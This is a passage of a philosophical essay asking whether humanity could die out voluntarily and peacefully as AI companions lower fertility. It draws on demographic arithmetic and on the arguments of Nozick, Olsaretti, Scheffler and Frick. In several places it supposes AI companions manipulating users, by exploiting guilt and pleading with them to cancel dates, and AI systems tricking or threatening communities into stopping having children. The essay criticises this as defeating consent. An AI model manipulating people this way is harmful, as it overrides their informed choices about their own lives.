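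Forcing Mara to have a child, or punishing her for not having one, would also interfere with her life far more than the company did. The messages took up some of her evenings, whereas forced motherhood would take away control of her body and commit her to raising a child for two decades. It would not give her back the life she would otherwise have had, because nobody knows what that life was. She might have gone on all hundred dates and disliked every man. And if manipulation entitled others to reverse the outcome, the state could take a child away from a woman whose boyfriend had manipulated her into having it, which hardly anyone would accept.

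At 45, Mara may not want to complain. She can drop the matter for herself, but that doesn't excuse the company, because other users received the same messages and some are still 33.

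## Do many free choices add up to a voluntary and peaceful end?

Suppose that at 30 Mara had seen everything the company knew about her, talked it over with her friends, and decided that she preferred her companion and her work to having a family. Suppose also that every other childless person decided just as freely, and that humanity eventually died out as a result. It would still be unclear whether humanity's end was voluntary, because nobody would have made a decision about humanity as a whole.

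### Who would have chosen it?

"The guests chose to leave" can mean that the guests agreed to end the party, or only that each of them chose to go home. If one has to pay a babysitter and another has an early train, the room can empty even though all of them would have liked the party to go on. Mara's decision was like one guest's decision to go home. She may have assumed that other people would have children, and been glad that they would.

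She would come closer to choosing the end if she knew that nearly everyone was deciding as she was, because people are often responsible for what they foresee. But she would still have almost no say in it, since the end would be coming whatever she did, and one more child among billions of people would hardly delay it.

It is hard to say what would count as humanity deciding to die out. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that people often use the word as if it named a kind of corporate entity, separate from its individual members. But a company can choose to close because it has a board, a way of putting the question to a vote and a rule about how many votes are enough, while humanity has none of these.

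### Twenty-three halvings

In Torres's scenario, where births stop everywhere, humanity lasts about another 120 years. Even then, today's babies would have to make the same choice when they grew up. Low fertility takes far longer. Suppose the total fertility rate settled at about 1.05, half of replacement level, so that each generation was half the size of the one before. Counting everyone now alive as one generation, the population after *n* more generations would be:

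N = 8.2 billion / 2ⁿ

If the population halved every generation, about 8 million people would be left after ten generations, about 7,800 after twenty, and 978 after twenty-three. At 30 years a generation, that would take 690 years. At a rate of 1.6 children per woman, getting below 1,000 people would take 59 generations, or nearly 1,800 years.

No population has ever kept its fertility low for so long. But Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, think low fertility is likely to last, because the average number of children women have over their lives has not rebounded in places where it has fallen low.

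Mara's generation can't make this choice for the people who come after it. The year 1336, before the Black Death reached Europe, is as far from 2026 as 690 years in the future, and nobody thinks the people alive then could have agreed on our behalf to how many children we would have. Each generation would have to choose again, in a world changed by earlier choices. *Long-term population projections* attributes part of the fall in fertility so far to better alternatives to having a child, and AI might keep improving those alternatives for centuries. Parenthood could also get worse. A woman in the twentieth generation might stay childless because a child would have hardly anyone to play with. Her decision could be sensible and well informed, even though earlier generations' choices had removed the option she wanted.

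The last few steps to extinction might not be free choices. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, warn that a small population can die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. If 978 people were spread evenly over the Earth's land, each would have an area about the size of Nepal, and many who wanted a partner would never meet one. If they all moved to one valley, a single epidemic or flood could end humanity through deaths that nobody chose, even after seven centuries of free decisions.

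### The five per cent who carry on

These figures assume that everyone behaves alike. Suppose instead that 95 per cent of people halve their numbers each generation while 5 per cent keep a fertility rate of 3. Three children per woman is 3/2.1, or about 1.43 times replacement, so the minority grows by 43 per cent each generation. If all children follow their parents' ways, the numbers in billions, rounded, are:

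| Generation | Majority | Minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.79 | 0.41 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 3.90 | 0.59 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.84 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.71 | 2.19 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 10.16 | 10.18 |

By the third generation the minority is larger, and by the fourth the total has begun to rise. After 270 years the majority has nearly vanished, but there are more people than at the start.

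Children don't always follow their parents, though. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, give the condition for this. If nobody joins the high-fertility group from outside, it shrinks whenever

p × F < 1

where F is the group's growth per generation before anyone leaves, and p is the share of its children who keep its ways. With F at 1.43, the minority needs to keep at least 70 per cent of its children. If it keeps 65 per cent, it shrinks by about 7 per cent a generation despite its large families.

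Newcomers to the high-fertility group don't necessarily stop the population's decline either. In an example from the same paper, women in that group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80 per cent of their children stay in it. Women in the other group have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of their children join the high-fertility group. The population still declines, though by only about 1.3 per cent a generation.

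Economists and demographers disagree about which case is more realistic. Collins and Page (2018) argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that children of large families tend to have large families, which pushes fertility back up. Galiani and Sosa (2025) reach a similar result in *Composition Beats Collapse*, using a model in which parents try to pass on their culture. In their simulations, groups that have many children and keep most of them in the group come to dominate, and extinction is unlikely even if fertility is now below replacement in every country.

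Arenberg and colleagues object that Collins and Page assume each generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's, even though culture and economic conditions have drastically reduced family sizes within a few generations. Large families are also getting smaller. Fertility fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all sixteen of the groups they divided Indian women into. In the United States, it fell by about 20 per cent between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, among the religious and the non-religious alike.

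This is a good reason to expect a long decline, but a single group anywhere that kept p × F a little above 1 would prevent extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 separate communities, and each has a 99 per cent chance of dwindling away. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Real communities influence each other, so the true chance would be higher. But free people usually disagree about how to live, so we would need an explanation if every community stopped having children.

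Everyone might stop having children for an innocent reason. If the world became so terrible that any child would suffer horribly, each person might separately decide against having one. AI companions are different because some people don't want them. A community that has rejected phones for religious reasons will also reject companions, and so will some of its members' grandchildren. To end humanity this way, AI would have to influence people who had refused its influence, and then their children. It could do this honestly only if they were willing to listen. As a system gets better at overcoming such refusals, the result becomes harder to call voluntary.

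### The people nobody influenced

People who never use an AI companion may still end up childless because others do. Suppose 100 men are looking for wives and 100 women are looking for husbands, and 40 of the men freely choose AI companions instead. At most 60 couples can form, so at least 40 women stay unpaired. Nobody manipulated these women or changed their minds. At least 80 people end up single, and at least half of them still want to marry.

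Every choice made in this town passes the test of freedom, but the women did not choose to be single. A woman may end up childless without having decided anything, because somebody else decided not to look for a partner. The freedom of the choices therefore can't show that the outcome was voluntary.

Robert Nozick would have resisted this conclusion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he imagined 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree on how attractive each person is. The most attractive woman and man marry each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last woman can marry only the last man or nobody. Nozick held that her choice is still voluntary, because everyone who narrowed her options acted within their rights. Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, has answered that people don't choose voluntarily if they choose something only because they have no acceptable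 alternative, even if nobody did anything wrong in narrowing their options.

Olsaretti's view fits the word "voluntary" better. If a landslide blocks the only road out of a village, nobody has violated the villagers' rights, but it would be odd to say that they stay voluntarily. Nozick is right that the men did the women no wrong, but that is a separate point. If the last man gets a companion, the last woman has nothing left to choose between, so even Nozick's argument doesn't show that she chose to be single.

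Some of the 40 women might still have a child without a husband, or move to a town with more men. But people also influence each other's family plans even when they aren't competing for partners. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) refers to research on how decisions about children spread within families, workplaces and social networks. If Mara's colleagues stop having babies, her own wish for a baby may weaken, or she may just hear less about having one.

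### When everyone regrets the total

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. Travellers drove or flew in good weather and took the train only in bad weather, so fares didn't bring in enough money to keep it running. Each choice was sensible, but nobody had asked the travellers whether they would pay a little more to keep the railway. Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions. Mara's hundred cancelled dates were an example of it, and a childless world that resulted from billions of people's separate choices could be another.

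Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and each would be 10 points better off with a companion than with a family, whatever the others choose. Each also loses 0.02 points for every other adult who chooses a companion, because schools close and there are fewer young nurses and bus drivers. If all of them choose companions, each gains 10 points but loses 999 × 0.02, or about 20. They would all have been better off if they had all had families, even though each made the better choice for themselves given what the others did.

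In another kind of trap, as with the teenagers and their phones, what people want depends on what others do. Suppose a family is worth 12 to Mara if most of her friends have children, but only 4 if they don't, because she would be raising a child without company or help. A companion is worth 8 either way, so she prefers a family only if most of her friends have children. If her friends feel the same way, they could all end up with companions even though each of them would rather they all had families.

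The two cases call for different remedies, neither of which forces anyone to have a child. Mara and her friends only need to be confident that the others will go ahead, so a cheap scheme that brought prospective parents together might be enough. In the town of 1,000, a promise to have a family wouldn't help much, because everyone would gain by breaking it. People there might vote to tax themselves and pay parents an amount worth more than the 10 points they give up.

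Regret over the combined result doesn't make the individual choices involuntary. Drivers in a traffic jam all regret the jam, yet each of them chose to drive. But regret does rule out the claim that people wanted the combined result. It is also possible that nobody would regret it. People who agreed with Benatar would be pleased to see the schools close, and others might not mind.

### Could a vote settle it?

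If the problem is that nobody asked people about the combined result of their choices, a referendum could ask them. Suppose every adult on Earth votes on whether humanity should let itself die out, and 95 per cent say yes.

The remaining 5 per cent can go on having children, and if they have three each and those children keep their parents' views, their descendants will repopulate the world. The vote therefore leads to extinction only if someone stops them, which takes force, threats or trickery if they don't want to stop. A majority may bind a minority on some questions, such as which side of the road to drive on, because everyone has to do the same thing. Parenthood doesn't require a single answer, because some people can have children while others don't.

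Most of the people affected by the vote couldn't take part in it. If the population halved each generation, the people born after the vote would total about 8.2 billion, as many as were alive at the start. They couldn't have consented in advance. Later generations could hold their own votes, and one "no" might be enough to reverse the decline while there were still young people. But if AI advisers had taught the voters most of what they knew about families, a "yes" would raise the same doubts as one person's choice to stay childless, however many people voted for it.

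A vote could still help us find out what people want. If 80 per cent voted for humanity to continue while fertility stayed at 1.05, their private choices would be adding up to something they opposed. That would be a good argument for paying parents or building family flats, but it would give nobody the authority to make Mara have a child. People can want humanity to go on and still be entitled to leave having children to others.

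### What the last generations would lose

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2024) uses "afterlife" to mean the continuation of human life on Earth after one's own death. To find out how much people care about it, he borrows the setting of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early in this infertility scenario, so if it still horrifies us, the reason can't be grief over the premature deaths of people we love.

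Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do. A cancer researcher may work happily on a cure that she knows will come after her death, but she would have much less reason to do so if there were soon to be no patients. People who write for future readers, build institutions or keep up traditions also rely on others coming after them. Scheffler suspects that even the enjoyment of books, food and sex might fade, but is less sure of this. He thinks people would still want relief from severe pain, would probably still value their friends, and could still enjoy a game of Monopoly.

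One objection is that people would simply fear growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that even if robots could care for the last generation in comfort, he cannot believe people would face the end calmly. Capable AI might well provide such care and so remove one of the worst features of dying out, but on his view it wouldn't give the researcher back her reason to work. He also doubts that a new species of non-human persons would seem to us as good as our own survival, though it might be some consolation.

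Another objection is that the harm would come from the shock of finding out, so people who had always known they were the last would get used to it, as we get used to being mortal. Scheffler thinks they would be more likely to lack confidence in their activities from the start, but this is his intuition, and nobody has been able to test it. People might also find enough value in friendship and music to live well while still thinking it sad that nobody would follow.

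Scheffler also concludes that in some respects the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. We calmly accept that everyone now alive will die, but would treat the absence of new people as a catastrophe. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, replies that in James's story the present generation dies and no other replaces it. The combination may be what horrifies us, so we can't tell from the story which loss is worse. Hiller recommends that philosophers turn to social science, since how people value future generations is an empirical matter.

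James's characters also can't have children, whereas people in an AI-shaped decline could. If they found the approaching end as dreadful as Scheffler expects, some would presumably start having children again. But Scheffler also thinks people would be less keen to have children who would be among the last, so despair might speed up the decline. And if fertility were half the replacement rate, the end would be many centuries away. Mara's generation could enjoy its companions without much dread, and the losses Scheffler describes would fall mainly on people who had no part in the early choices.

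In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) asks what moral reason we have to keep the species going. One answer is that we should bring about as many happy lives as possible, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain humanity. Fanciullo explains that Frick compares humanity in this respect to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures.

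The second answer requires much less of people. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible has a reason to prefer nine billion people to eight, but someone who values humanity as one values a language wants only enough people to keep it going. Welsh can survive without any particular person learning it. On this view, Mara's childlessness would be compatible with valuing humanity, and so would a much smaller population. There would be a problem only if too few other people were willing to have children. Even then, humanity's value would affect whether its end was acceptable, but not whether anyone had chosen that end.

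Handfield, another philosopher, thinks the most important reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour survival for a time, but he expects them eventually to favour ending the species. If he is right about the attachments, the strongest reasons for continuing will belong to people who don't exist yet, so people alive now can't weigh them. That is another reason to doubt that we could settle the matter for them.

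### Is anyone wronged?

Someone untroubled by all this can argue that nobody would have a complaint:

1. A choice wrongs somebody only if it violates a claim that person has.
2. People who are never born have no claims, since there is nobody to have them.
3. No living person has a claim that someone else should marry or have a child.
4. So people who freely stay childless wrong nobody, however many of them there are.

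The third step is very hard to deny. If the 40 unmarried women had a claim to husbands, some men would have a duty to marry them. If the last generation had a claim to successors, some women would have a duty to get pregnant. Mara has no duty to her aunts to have a child, even if they are disappointed that she doesn't. Spreading the duty across everyone doesn't help, because a particular woman would eventually have to bear the child.

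A defender of the last generation can instead ask for some provision for its old age. People who bring children into a shrinking world owe them this, and so do the governments that saw the decline coming. They could save money, train nurses or build robots. If everyone left an old man to starve, the people who failed to provide for him would have wronged him, not the people who had no children.

Frick's argument gives a reason to doubt the first step. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, its loss could be a reason for regret, and perhaps for moral criticism, even though no individual could complain of it. If the owner of the last copy of a great poem burns it, they may violate nobody's claim, but many people would still think they had done something bad. This means only that something valuable can be lost without anyone being wronged. It doesn't establish a duty to have children.

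The argument is sound enough as a defence of Mara, and officials can't use it to justify interfering with her. But it is about what people owe each other, and it would hold just as well if most childless people had longed for families and found no partner, so it can't show that the end was voluntary. It also doesn't defend a company that tricked Mara out of looking for a partner.

### Peace without consent

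The world could empty entirely peacefully whether people chose freely or stopped going out because their AI companions pleaded with them every Friday evening. In both cases, the last people would die in bed. That peace matters a good deal, because an end by massacre would be incomparably worse.

So manipulation is compatible with peace but not with consent. Like the islanders whose doctor lied to them, people who stay single because a company exploited their guilt haven't consented to childlessness. They have even less claim to have consented for those who wanted partners and couldn't find them, or for people born 600 years later.

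How an AI system influences people matters most when it reaches the communities that go on having children. If the system accepts their refusal to stop, humanity survives. If it threatens them into stopping, humanity's end isn't peaceful. If it tricks them, the end may be peaceful, but they haven't consented to it. The end could be both peaceful and voluntary if every such community heard an honest case for stopping, including the objections, and agreed. Their children would also have to hear it and agree, and any of them could refuse.
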